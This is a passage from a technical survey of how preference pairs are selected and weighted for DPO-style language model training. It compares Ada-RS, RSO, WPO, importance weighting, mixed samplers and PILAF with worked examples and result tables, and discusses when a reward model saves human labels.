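RSO's test has the same form but uses the reward of a single response. In Ada-RS, exp(Δ/β_rs) is the product of exp(r(x,y_w)/β_rs) and exp(−r(x,y_l)/β_rs). Ada-RS therefore favours preferred responses with high rewards, as RSO does, but it favours rejected responses with low rewards just as strongly, and RSO would almost never accept those. The responses Ada-RS accepts do not follow the target policy, so RSO's Theorem 1 does not apply to them.

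Unlike RS-DPO, Ada-RS compares each gap with the widest one for the same prompt, so every prompt contributes at least one pair. When all the responses have the same reward, every gap equals Δ_max, and the formula accepts every pair even though neither response is preferred. An implementation should remove such ties.

Ge and colleagues at PayPal used the method to teach a shopping assistant when to reason at length before calling a tool such as product search. A response earns 1 for a correct tool call and loses α·s for each sentence of reasoning, where s is the share of the prompt's responses that are correct. The penalty for long reasoning is therefore larger on easy prompts. For each prompt, a teacher model wrote three responses with reasoning and three without. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with DPO plus an ordinary fine-tuning term, and tested it on 2,510 tool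 calls in simulated conversations.

The baselines included the untrained model with reasoning always on or always off, supervised fine-tuning, ordinary DPO, and DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning was the most accurate but wrote the longest outputs. Ordinary DPO still reasoned on every prompt. Ada-RS came close to the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning with far shorter outputs. The team varied β_rs while selecting from 120,000 candidate pairs:

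| β_rs | Pairs used | Accuracy | Average output tokens | Share of calls with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96,000 | 84.1% | 237 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 86,000 | 86.3% | 233 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53,000 | 89.2% | 88 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 28,000 | 89.7% | 85 | 17% |
| Near 0 | 12,000 | 90.0% | 87 | 13% |

As β_rs approaches zero, only the pairs with the widest gap remain, which is the same as best-against-worst pairing except for ties. This setting gave the highest accuracy with an eighth of the training pairs used at β_rs = 1. It reduces only the amount of training, because every setting starts from the same generated responses. With 2,510 test calls, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the accuracies in the last three rows are too close to rank. The case for random acceptance depends on the β_rs = 0.1 setting, which used reasoning least often.

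Pair selection did not work without the fine-tuning term. When the team removed the term at β_rs = 0.1, accuracy fell to 63.8% and the model reasoned on every prompt.

### Importance weights and effective sample size

Instead of discarding responses, one can keep them all and multiply each one's contribution to the loss by an importance weight,

w(x,y) = π_target(y|x)/π_sampling(y|x),

where π_sampling is the policy that generated the responses. A response that the target policy produces twice as often as the sampling policy counts double. On average, the weighted sample then behaves like a sample from the target policy. If the responses come from the reference policy, the weight is exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), and the unknown Z(x) disappears once one divides the weights by their sum.

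In the RSO example with four equally likely responses, the relative weights at β = 0.5 are 54.6, 20.1, 7.4 and 1. Averages therefore depend mostly on the best response and vary more than they would with four equal weights. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

It is 4 if all four weights are equal and 1 if one response has all the weight. Here it is 83.1²/3,440, or 2.0.

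| β | Share of the largest weight | Effective sample size | Average number accepted by rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With 64 draws from this reference policy at β = 0.5, weighting gives an effective sample of about 32, while statistical rejection sampling with a fixed maximum accepts about 24. In large samples, weighting's effective sample is never smaller than the number rejection accepts. The weights average 1 and never exceed the maximum, M, so their squares average at most M. The effective share of the sample is 1 divided by the average squared weight, so it is at least 1/M, which is the acceptance rate. Weighting therefore makes better use of the generated responses, but it requires training on all 64 instead of about 24, so rejection makes better use of training compute.

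When pairs are fixed, rejection sampling has the advantage instead. If each pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights, a good response paired with a poor one gets little weight. The 64 responses form 32 such pairs, with an effective sample size of about 8. Rejection sampling accepts 24 responses, which can be matched with one another to form 12 pairs. The effective sample size can be high even if good responses are missing from the pool.

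### WPO: weighting existing pairs

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced Weighted Preference Optimization, which reweights preference pairs from other models so that they resemble the current policy's own output. If we generated pairs from the current policy indefinitely and kept only those that matched a labelled pair in the dataset, each pair would appear in proportion to π(y_w|x)·π(y_l|x). WPO skips the generation and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight based on this product.

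This weight is not divided by the probability under the models that wrote the responses, so it is not strictly an importance weight. The raw product of token probabilities would also be unusable, because a 100-token response with a typical probability of 0.6 per token is 83 million times as likely as one with 0.5, and a few pairs would get almost all the weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the geometric average of the token probabilities, which reduces that ratio to 1.2. This keeps the effective sample size high, but the weighting no longer exactly matches the imagined procedure. They also divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token drawn from the model at that point. Otherwise, prompts on which the model is confident would get more weight.

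They trained two models on 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses by various models, and averaged the results of five runs. On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral 7-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected win rate of 24.4% with WPO, compared with 20.6% with DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 33.8% and 28.2%. When the training data also included the model's own responses, Llama's gain over DPO shrank to 1.6 points, as expected, since WPO corrects for data from other models. With the mixed data, Llama scored 66.7% on grade-school math problems after WPO, compared with 75.1% after DPO.

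Weighting only by the probability of the rejected response gave nearly the full gain, while weighting only by the probability of the preferred response was worse than DPO in most settings. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it matters more that rejected responses come from the current policy than that preferred ones do.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later found evidence for the opposite in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on a stronger model's correct solutions, then applied DPO with a correct solution preferred and an incorrect one rejected. On programming problems, incorrect solutions from smaller models worked better than the trained model's own in all 18 combinations they tried. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model and a fixed set of candidates, rejecting solutions that were less likely under the reference policy, which WPO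 would give less weight, gave 63.1% correct, compared with 61.9% for rejecting more likely ones.

Cai and colleagues suggest that a model's own failures are often near misses, too similar to the correct solution to provide a useful contrast. WPO's tests used open-ended instructions, where a rejected response is often less good rather than wrong. A rejected response's probability under the current policy is therefore not a reliable guide to its value across tasks.

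### The same pool under each rule

Suppose the current policy has generated six responses, A to F, with rewards 3, 2.5, 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The table shows the pairs each rule produces, with the preferred response first. It uses β = β_rs = 0.5 and, for RS-DPO, η = 0.85 and τ = 1. RSO goes through the pool in random order and keeps two responses. The small-gap rule uses the gaps between these rewards in place of gaps from a DPO-trained model.

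| Rule | Resulting pairs |
|---|---|
| Best against worst | A–F |
| West-of-N | A–F, for training the reward model |
| Best against random | A with any of the other five |
| Best against the lowest of five | A–F (83% of the time) or A–E (17%) |
| RS-DPO | A–D, A–E, A–F, B–E, B–F, C–F, D–F |
| Smallest gaps | A–B, B–C, D–E |
| Ada-RS | A–F always, B–F 37% of the time, C–F 14%, A–E 5%, each other pair under 2% |
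| RSO | A–B (75% of the time), A–C (20%), another pair (5%) |
| Importance weights | All 15, with 62% of the weight on A–B, 23% on A–C and 8% on B–C |
| WPO | All the pairs it is given, with similar weights |

WPO changes little here because all six responses come from the current policy and the rule doesn't use their rewards. RS-DPO's list includes the pair D–F, which trains the model to favour a response with a below-average reward. The quality of the preferred response mattered a lot in Pan and colleagues' experiments, so it may be better to also require that this response come from the top of the pool.

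F is the rejected response in about 93% of the pairs that Ada-RS accepts. This is useful if F is a typical bad answer, but if F is garbled text that the model would rarely write, the policy learns little from avoiding it. RSO almost never selects F. Its most common pair, A–B, is close to what the target policy would produce, but the reward gap is only 0.5. Under Bradley–Terry, even if the rewards are exactly right, a human labeller would prefer A to B only 62% of the time, compared with 98% for A over F.

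## How the choice of compared responses affects estimation

In the six-response example, RSO usually pairs A with B, which are hard for a labeller to rank, while the best and worst responses, A and F, are easy to rank. Which pair is more useful for training the policy depends on whether labels or training steps are scarce, and on how well the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices.

### The maximum-likelihood argument

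Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Liu and colleagues base RSO on the argument that estimating the target policy this way requires labelled pairs sampled from that policy. DPO does not meet this requirement, even when its pairs come from the reference policy.

The claim would be correct if the data were bare responses. Someone who fits a distribution by maximising the average of log π(y|x) needs samples from that distribution, and samples from another source give an estimate of that source. In preference learning, however, the model predicts the label and takes the pair as given. Suppose a pair appears with probability q(y1,y2|x) and the labeller picks y1. The probability of both events is

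q(y1,y2|x) · σ(β log(π(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)) − β log(π(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x))).

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and log q does not depend on the policy being trained. The same policy therefore maximises the likelihood for any q, so the DPO loss is a maximum-likelihood loss for pairs from any source. Liu and colleagues themselves note that the preference formula does not depend on how the two responses are distributed.

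The argument would also be an objection to RSO, which trains its ranking model on the same human comparisons that DPO uses. If the target policy could not be estimated from those comparisons, neither could the ranking model that RSO uses to approximate that policy.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that with unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted sum of errors, one for each pair. Each error is the KL divergence between the true preference probabilities for that pair and the fitted ones, and its weight is how often the pair is compared. If some reward function reproduces all the true probabilities, every error can be zero at once, so the fitted model matches the true probabilities for all pairs that the data can contain, whatever their weights.

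This result holds only if the compared pairs connect the responses. In the example with rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, comparing the first response with the second and the third with the fourth leaves the gap between the second and third unknown. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a response never appears in the data, the DPO loss is equally low for a wide range of probabilities of that response. Pan and colleagues add that DPO has no gradient that would raise the probability of a good response missing from the data.

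A strict maximum-likelihood estimate of the target policy also requires labels that follow the preference probabilities. RSO's pseudo-labels do not, so its training does not produce such an estimate either. If A beats B 62% of the time, human labellers will sometimes choose B, but an accurate ranking model picks A every time. With these labels, a policy free to take any form could keep reducing the loss by widening the gap between A and B without limit. In practice, the number of training steps limits the gap.

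### When preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry

The distribution of pairs matters much more when no reward function fits the preferences. Suppose y1 beats y2 60% of the time, y2 beats y3 90%, and y1 beats y3 55%. These preferences have a consistent order, but Bradley–Terry requires y1 to beat y3 about 93% of the time.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure such inconsistency by adding the log-odds around a triangle (y1 over y2, y2 over y3, and y3 over y1). The sum is zero under Bradley–Terry, but here it is 0.41 + 2.20 − 0.20 ≈ 2.4. They average the square of this sum over random triples and prove that this average is zero exactly when a Bradley–Terry model fits. A larger network can reduce the error from limited capacity, and more data can reduce the error from a small sample, but neither removes the error from inconsistent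 triangles.

Pukdee and colleagues found the same error floor in a test on synthetic data. When the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, increasing the data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons cut the average error in the preference probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When they did not, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points.

How often each pair is sampled determines which errors remain in the fitted model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, consider pairs of responses drawn independently from the same distribution. At DPO's optimum, the fitted model gives each response the correct average win rate against sampled opponents, although its win rates for individual pairs may be wrong. DPO's implied rewards therefore rank responses by their average win rate. In the example, y1 ranks first if y3 makes up less than 22% of the sampled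 responses, and y2 ranks first if y3 makes up more. Chen and colleagues prove that, unless the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, DPO's solution depends on the sampling distribution, even among distributions that include every response.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* studies populations whose members have different preferences, so a single reward function may not fit their pooled choices. In one of its examples, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data that covers every response.

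A policy with too few adjustable parameters can cause similar problems even when the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which the relative frequency of the pairs determines whether DPO moves the policy in the right direction, the wrong direction, or not at all.

These results justify RSO better than the likelihood argument does. If the model must make errors, they should be about responses that a good policy rarely gives. Sampling from the target policy puts more weight on comparisons between good responses. In the example, when the share of y3 is low, y1 ranks first, and y1 is the response that beats both others head to head.

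Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, make this reasoning precise. They define δ(y,y') as the difference between the true reward gap between two responses and the gap implied by the current policy. They prove that the current policy's objective value is below the optimum by at most the average of δ(y,y') when y comes from the target policy and y' from the current policy. They offer this as an alternative explanation of why RSO works. Taken literally, though, the bound supports comparing one response from each policy, whereas RSO samples both from the target.

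Favouring good responses also has a drawback when training repeats. Chen and colleagues model rounds of training in which the current policy supplies some of the new response pairs and part of the new reference policy. If preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, strong updates can make the policy cycle indefinitely. If the responses have a clear ranking and the current policy becomes the new reference each round, the policy eventually gives only one response.

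### How much one label reveals

Even when Bradley–Terry holds, the choice of pairs affects how many labels are needed. If the reward gap is Δ, a labeller prefers the better response with probability p = σ(Δ). The derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to Δ is 1 − p when the better response wins and −p when it loses. Its average square is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label pins down the gap:

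p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |

A label is most informative when either response is equally likely to win. A long run of evenly split labels shows that the gap between the responses is close to zero, while a long run of wins for one response fits a gap of 4 about as well as a gap of 5.

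How much a comparison teaches a reward model depends on how the two responses differ, as well as on how uncertain the label is. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) show in *PILAF* that the information a comparison carries about all the model's parameters equals p(1 − p) multiplied by g·gᵀ, where p is the probability that the first response is preferred and g is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards with respect to the parameters. For two nearly identical responses, p(1 − p) is near its maximum because their rewards are almost equal, but g is almost zero, so comparing them teaches the model almost nothing. The best pairs to label are therefore similar in quality but different in content.

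All this concerns estimating the size of a gap, but it is easiest to tell which response is better when the gap is wide. A single label is right 95% of the time at a gap of 3 and 55% of the time at a gap of 0.2. A reward model that only has to order responses therefore does well on wide gaps even if it estimates their size badly. Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this by spreading the true scores evenly without changing their order, which widened the smallest gaps. The trained model then ordered more pairs correctly, especially when data were scarce.

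The analysis combines gap size with a second quantity, connectivity, which depends on how far two candidate reward functions can disagree on the responses that matter at test time while agreeing on the compared pairs. When connectivity is low, the comparisons cannot tell the two functions apart. In synthetic data where the losing responses ranged from very bad to very good, both extremes lowered connectivity, and accuracy tended to be poor when connectivity was low.

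On real data, simple reward models were trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested on UltraFeedback prompts. SHP, a dataset of ranked forum answers, had narrower gaps than HH (8.8 against 10.8) but nearly five times the connectivity, and training on it gave higher accuracy (78.4% against 74.0%). UltraFeedback's own pairs had the widest gaps, the second-highest connectivity and the best accuracy, 82.2%. However, PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity and still slightly outperformed HH, and four datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

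### Target-policy pairs in the four-response example

We can use the information formula to test RSO's prescription directly. At β = 0.5, the target policy assigns the four responses probabilities of 66%, 24%, 9% and 1%. One design compares all six pairs equally often. The other draws both responses from the target policy and discards draws that give the same response twice, so 63% of its comparisons are between the best two responses and under 5% involve the worst. Suppose each design gets 1,000 labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

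| | All pairs equally often | Both from the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, gap between the best two | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Standard error, gap between best and worst | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Expected shortfall in the objective | 0.0038 | 0.0043 |

The last row gives the expected loss from optimizing a policy for the estimated rewards instead of the true ones, measured in reward minus β times the KL divergence. For small errors, this loss is the variance of the reward error under the target policy, divided by 2β.

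Target-policy pairs need fewer than half as many labels to estimate the gap between the best two responses, but over eight times as many to estimate the gap between the best and the worst. Overall they do slightly worse, even though the shortfall weights errors by the target policy's probabilities. The target policy seldom gives the worst response, so that response appears in few comparisons, and the estimate of its reward is poor enough to affect the overall result. Other rewards could change the ranking, and a real model generalizes across similar responses, whereas this calculation treats all four separately. The calculation is still a counterexample to the claim that target-policy pairs are always the best way to estimate the target policy.

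### Mixed samplers and the number of training steps

Shi and colleagues instead examine how many gradient steps DPO needs. They study a simple setting with a finite set of responses, a separate parameter for each, and rewards between 0 and 1. Training starts at the reference policy and uses exact gradients, calculated from the true preference probabilities of all pairs.

DPO converges slowly because of the logistic function. Each pair updates the policy in proportion to the error in its predicted probability p, which is roughly p(1 − p)δ, where δ is the error in the pair's reward gap. When the gap is wide, p(1 − p) is small, so the update is too weak. Sampling pairs in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)) cancels this factor. With the right learning rate, one step then removes the first-order error and leaves only terms of order δ².

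Such a sampler is easy to build because

1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ).

The constant 2 corresponds to uniformly random pairs. The two exponentials correspond to pairs with one response drawn in proportion to exp(r) and the other in proportion to exp(−r), so a response that is probably good is compared with one that is probably bad. Shi and colleagues call the mixture of these two kinds of pairs DPO-Mix-R. It requires the true rewards, so they also propose DPO-Mix-P, which replaces r with the current policy's implied reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

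They prove the following limits on the largest error in any reward gap after T steps:

| Steps | Uniform pairs: 0.588^T | DPO-Mix-R: 0.5^(2^T − 1) | DPO-Mix-P: 0.611^(2^T − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000000005 | 0.0000002 |

With uniform pairs, the error bound shrinks by a constant factor per step (linear convergence). With the mixed samplers, the exponent in the bound roughly doubles each step (quadratic convergence). Guaranteeing an error below one millionth takes 27 steps with uniform pairs and five with either mixed sampler. The team also constructs a case with three responses in which uniform sampling converges no faster than linearly, so the difference is not just due to a looser proof.

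The mixture favors pairs with large reward gaps much less strongly than best-against-worst selection does. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a pair with the largest possible gap appears only 27% more often than a pair with equal rewards. With exact gradients, sampling a pair more often is the same as giving it more weight in the loss, so a developer could get the same speed by reweighting uniformly sampled pairs.

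The theorem is about training efficiency, not about reducing the number of human labels. An exact gradient assumes that the preference probability of every pair is known, which would take unlimited labels.

Real training uses noisy gradients. For noise of scale s below 1/576, Shi and colleagues prove that the mixed samplers reduce the typical error to at most 14s in a number of steps that grows only with log(1/s). For this guarantee, DPO-Mix-P also needs rejection sampling to remove some pairs that look too easy. When the current policy implies a gap above 1, the sampler randomly rejects some of the tilted pairs, keeping 41% at an implied gap of 2 and 15% at a gap of 3. Shi and colleagues do not prove a corresponding limit on how well uniform sampling can do with noise, so the theoretical separation covers only exact gradients. However, the mixed samplers also did better in noisy simulations.

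A related analysis, *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025), likewise derives a better convergence bound for large-gap pairs that agree with the current policy's ranking. This is consistent with the information formula, because large-gap pairs can speed up training when their labels are already reliable, even though each new human label on them provides little information about the size of the gap.

### Tests of the mixed sampler on language models

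The practical version departs from the theory because sampling uniformly over all possible texts would produce gibberish. In some pairs, both responses come from the current policy π. In the others, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π^1.5·π_ref^(−0.5), which exaggerates the changes training has made to the reference model π_ref, and the other comes from one proportional to π^0.5·π_ref^0.5, which halves them. The sampler approximates both distributions by combining the two models' scores for each next token.

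Shi and colleagues trained models for three rounds on two prompt sets, Safe-RLHF and Iterative-Prompt. A reward model supplied the labels as probabilities instead of fixed choices, which avoids the problem with RSO's pseudo-labels. The table shows how often the final models beat the reference model on test prompts, averaged over three training runs.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
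|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The mixed sampler improves on reference-policy pairs by 7.4 and 5.4 points, but sampling from the current policy alone improves on them by 5.0 and 4.5. The 0.9-point difference on Iterative-Prompt is smaller than the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the final responses. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that reward-model scores are not enough, and say they lacked the resources for standard benchmarks.

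### When better preferred responses help

Kim and colleagues study the effect of improving one side of the pair. They start from a condition for a single DPO step, again with separate parameters for each response. A response's probability rises if its true win rate against its opponents in the data is higher than the rate the current policy implies, falls if the true rate is lower, and stays the same if the response never appears in the data.

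In a real network, the probabilities of similar texts rise and fall together. When the team took one training step on a single pair, the preferred response became more probable, and so did a response with a similar meaning. After a step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses had become less probable. The team attributes this partly to the effect that training on one pair has on the responses in other pairs.

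To avoid that complication, they use a model in which each response is a number that the policy draws from a normal distribution. The reward falls with the squared distance from the ideal answer. They compare pairs of two random responses with pairs that match the best of K responses against a random one. If the policy is far from the ideal, the best of K is usually an extreme draw, and the pair carries far more information about how to move the policy than a random pair does. If the policy is already centred on the ideal, the best response lies near the middle of the distribution, and the pair carries only 50% to 75% as much information as a random pair. Best-of-K selection therefore helps most early in training, when the policy is still far from the ideal.

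The formula sets p(1 − p) to 0.25 for every pair, which treats the two responses as equally likely to be preferred. This matches the policy's own predictions at the start of a round, when it equals its reference policy. But the true gap between the best of K responses and a random one may be wide, and then each human label reveals less than the formula suggests. The advantage when the policy is far from the ideal is therefore clearer for training than for labelling.

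The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model on UltraFeedback, replacing the preferred responses with the highest-scoring of several samples. This model beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round, with new samples from the improved model, raised this to 58.6%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection in the second round, because that model also had more training.

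### PILAF: choosing pairs for people to label

PILAF (Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback) addresses label efficiency more directly. Feng and colleagues note that DPO's gradient depends on errors in preference probabilities, while the gradient of the true objective depends on errors in reward gaps. Like Shi and colleagues, they remove this mismatch by sampling pairs in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), but they start from the current policy instead of uniform sampling. To first order, a DPO step then moves the policy in the direction that improves the true objective fastest.

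The practical procedure has three steps:

1. For half of the prompts, draw both responses from the current policy.
2. For the other half, draw one response from a policy pushed further away from the reference and the other from a policy pulled back towards it.
3. Have someone label each pair, and train with DPO.

PILAF uses one policy shifted away from the reference policy π_ref and another shifted toward it, with β setting the exponents. At PILAF's setting of β = 0.1, the two policies are proportional to π^1.1·π_ref^(−0.1) and π^0.9·π_ref^0.1. These shifts are one fifth as strong as those in the practical sampler of Shi and colleagues. PILAF doesn't need a reward model to choose the pairs.

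The same sampling rule also spreads information well across pairs. Each pair's frequency contains a factor 1/(p(1 − p)) and each label's information contains a factor p(1 − p), so these factors cancel in the total information from each pair. In the four-response example, once the current policy is close to the target, the expected shortfall with 1,000 labels is 0.0035. Drawing pairs only from the target policy would take about 23% more labels to reach the same shortfall, and drawing them uniformly would take about 9% more. The word "optimal" in the paper's title is slightly too strong, because always comparing the best response with one of the other three, in the right proportions, would do about 1% better.

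For larger models, Feng and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to d/n for any reward function the policy can represent, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labels. The proof lets n grow without limit, but language models have billions of parameters and are usually trained on far fewer labels. The result therefore explains the design but guarantees little about the shortfall in such models.

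The PILAF experiments used HH prompts and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with a reward model in place of human labellers. The comparison covers the second round of training, because in the first round the current policy equals the reference, so PILAF has no effect.

| Source of the pairs, second round | Reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
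| Best and worst of 8, by DPO's implied reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference, with a modified loss | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. A developer who collected labels only for the pairs used up to that point would also need about 40% fewer labels. Tilted responses require running both the current model and the reference model, so generating a PILAF pair takes three units of compute on average, compared with two for an ordinary pair and eight for best-of-8. With 40% fewer pairs, PILAF therefore reduces total generation compute by only about 10% relative to ordinary pairs.

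When the simulated labeller judged new pairs at every training step, ordinary sampling almost matched PILAF's reward (−4.96 against −4.88), but the model it trained ended further from the reference policy, with a divergence of 21.5 against 15.4. In all these tests, the same labeller also scored the final models, and its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model by design. Human labellers are less consistent, and nearly even choices may tire them or make them careless, which would make close pairs less useful.

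### Where these prescriptions conflict with RSO

RSO takes both responses from the target policy from the start. PILAF and the practical sampler of Shi and colleagues follow the current policy as it changes, and deliberately make the two responses in some pairs more different. As training succeeds, the current policy approaches the target, so the methods become more similar and half of PILAF's pairs become the kind that RSO uses. The methods still differ in whether they also compare good responses with clearly worse ones.

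The one-step condition of Kim and colleagues shows why they should. B is the second best of the six responses in the pool. If all six start out equally likely, the target policy would raise B's probability from 17% to 24%. But RSO mostly compares B with A, and B wins only 38% of those comparisons. At the start of DPO training, the policy implies a 50% win rate for every response, so training on these comparisons lowers B's probability. The comparisons provide evidence that A is better than B, but little information about how much better both are than D, E and F. Only pairs that include the weaker responses provide that information, and they make up less than 5% of RSO's pairs in this example.

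Best-against-worst selection has the opposite fault because it keeps only wide-gap pairs. Under the theory of mixed samplers, these pairs should be somewhat more common than they would be by chance. The earlier experiments are broadly consistent with this. A moderately bad rejected response worked better than the worst of several hundred, and two responses from the top of the pool made a poor pair.

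RSO's pseudo-labels cost almost nothing, however, so information per label matters less than the number of training steps and the accuracy of the ranking model. The convergence results are therefore more relevant here than the results on label information, and they suggest adding some pairs that match a good response with a bad one to RSO's data. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues used RSO as a baseline, so the size of any benefit from this mixture is untested.

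How much information each label provides still matters for the human comparisons used to train the ranking model. A developer could choose these comparisons with PILAF, train the ranking model on the resulting labels, and then use rejection sampling to build the policy's training pairs.

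## Coverage, and why a reward model can save human labels

RSO and RAFT collect no human labels beyond the comparisons that train their reward model. DPO can train a policy directly on those same comparisons, so it is not obvious how training a reward model first could produce a better policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point to the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing data cannot add information about its source. Training a reward model can lose some of the information in the human labels, and sampling new responses from the policy adds no human judgements.

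### When the detour changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as DPO. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that some policy implies through DPO's formula, r = β log(π/π_ref). Fitting it to the comparisons is then the same as minimising the DPO loss, so the best-fitting reward is β log(π̂/π_ref), where π̂ is the policy DPO would find. The target policy for this reward is π̂ itself, by the same algebra that leads to the DPO loss. The proof holds for any number of comparisons, however badly they cover the possible responses, but it assumes perfect optimisation and a policy network that can represent the solution.

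Any real advantage must therefore come from a difference in how well the two models learn from limited data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* proposes that a reward model may generalise better than a policy from the same number of labels, because rewards are simpler than policies. The policy would then benefit from this better generalisation by training on the reward model's labels for new responses. Similarly, in semi-supervised learning, a model trained on a few labelled examples labels many more. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to explain why RSO beat DPO and why RAFT beat fine-tuning on preferred responses, but they do not prove it for either method.

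### Why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a maze. Checking that a finished path reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than finding the right direction at every point. They call this difference a generation-verification gap.

A language model has a similar problem because it chooses one token at a time and must allow for what is likely to follow. Suppose a response has two tokens, and its reward is 2 if the second token is C and 0 otherwise. The reference policy starts with A or B equally often, then writes C 90% of the time after A and 10% after B. At β = 1, the target policy starts with A 80% of the time because A usually leads to C, even though the reward does not depend on the first token. A policy has to learn this extra preference, which comes from the reference policy as much as from the reward.

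Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove this effect for two-token responses in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. Each token has d features, and only k of them affect the reward of the first token. After n comparisons, a method that looks for a reward with at most k relevant features has a squared error of order k·log(d)/n. Every method that estimates DPO's implied reward has an error of at least order d/n, because the value of what comes next depends on all the features.

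One cited finding is that an effective reward model may use only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With k = 50 relevant features out of d = 1,000, k·log(d) is about 345, so reward learning would need roughly a third as many labels, ignoring the unknown constants.

The proved advantage, however, depends on searching through all sets of k features, which is impractical when d is large. For a practical substitute, Shi, Song and colleagues prove only an error of order √(k·log(d)/n). This guarantee is worse than d/n when n is about d², where DPO's lower limit begins to apply. In the simplest linear model, where the reward and the policy share the same parameters, they find no difference in the number of labels needed.

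An earlier analysis, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024), describes the same trade-off differently. As Shi, Song and colleagues summarise it, the error is of order √(d_R/n) with a reward model and d_P/n with DPO, where n is the number of labels and d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy parameters. On these rates, the reward model gives a smaller error only while labels are scarce, with n below d_P²/d_R. With 100 reward parameters and 10,000 policy parameters, DPO catches up at a million labels.

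### Tests with the same human labels

Swamy and colleagues ran the most direct test of using a reward model in this way, on TL;DR summaries with the Pythia models. They compared two methods that started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same human comparisons, DPO loss and settings. The first was ordinary DPO, trained directly on the comparisons. In the second, the policy generated 25 responses per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best against the worst.

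With the same number of training steps, the second route clearly won in GPT-4o evaluations, and ordinary DPO did not catch up even after a second pass over the human comparisons. Applying the selection step to a policy already trained with DPO improved it further, again without new labels.

Unlike the RSO and RAFT experiments, this one also varied the number of human comparisons. The reward-model route stayed about 10 to 12 points ahead as the team shrank the training set. The number of labels this lead saves depends on how quickly DPO's win rate rises as labels are added. If it rises slowly, DPO may need several times as many labels to gain 10 points.

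To find the cause, the team added prompts from the fine-tuning data. This nearly tripled the number of pseudo-labelled pairs but barely changed the win rate, so a larger training set is an unlikely explanation. The team learned more by comparing three kinds of reward model, all trained from the same starting model on the same labels. The first gave a whole response a single score, the second had to build its score from the policy's token probabilities, and the third was DPO's implied reward, which also subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities. The first predicted held-out human choices best, and DPO's reward did worst. The ranking was the same when the team used the models to pick the best of many responses.

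Reward models much smaller than the policy picked responses nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size. This fits the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, although it does not directly measure how complex either task is.

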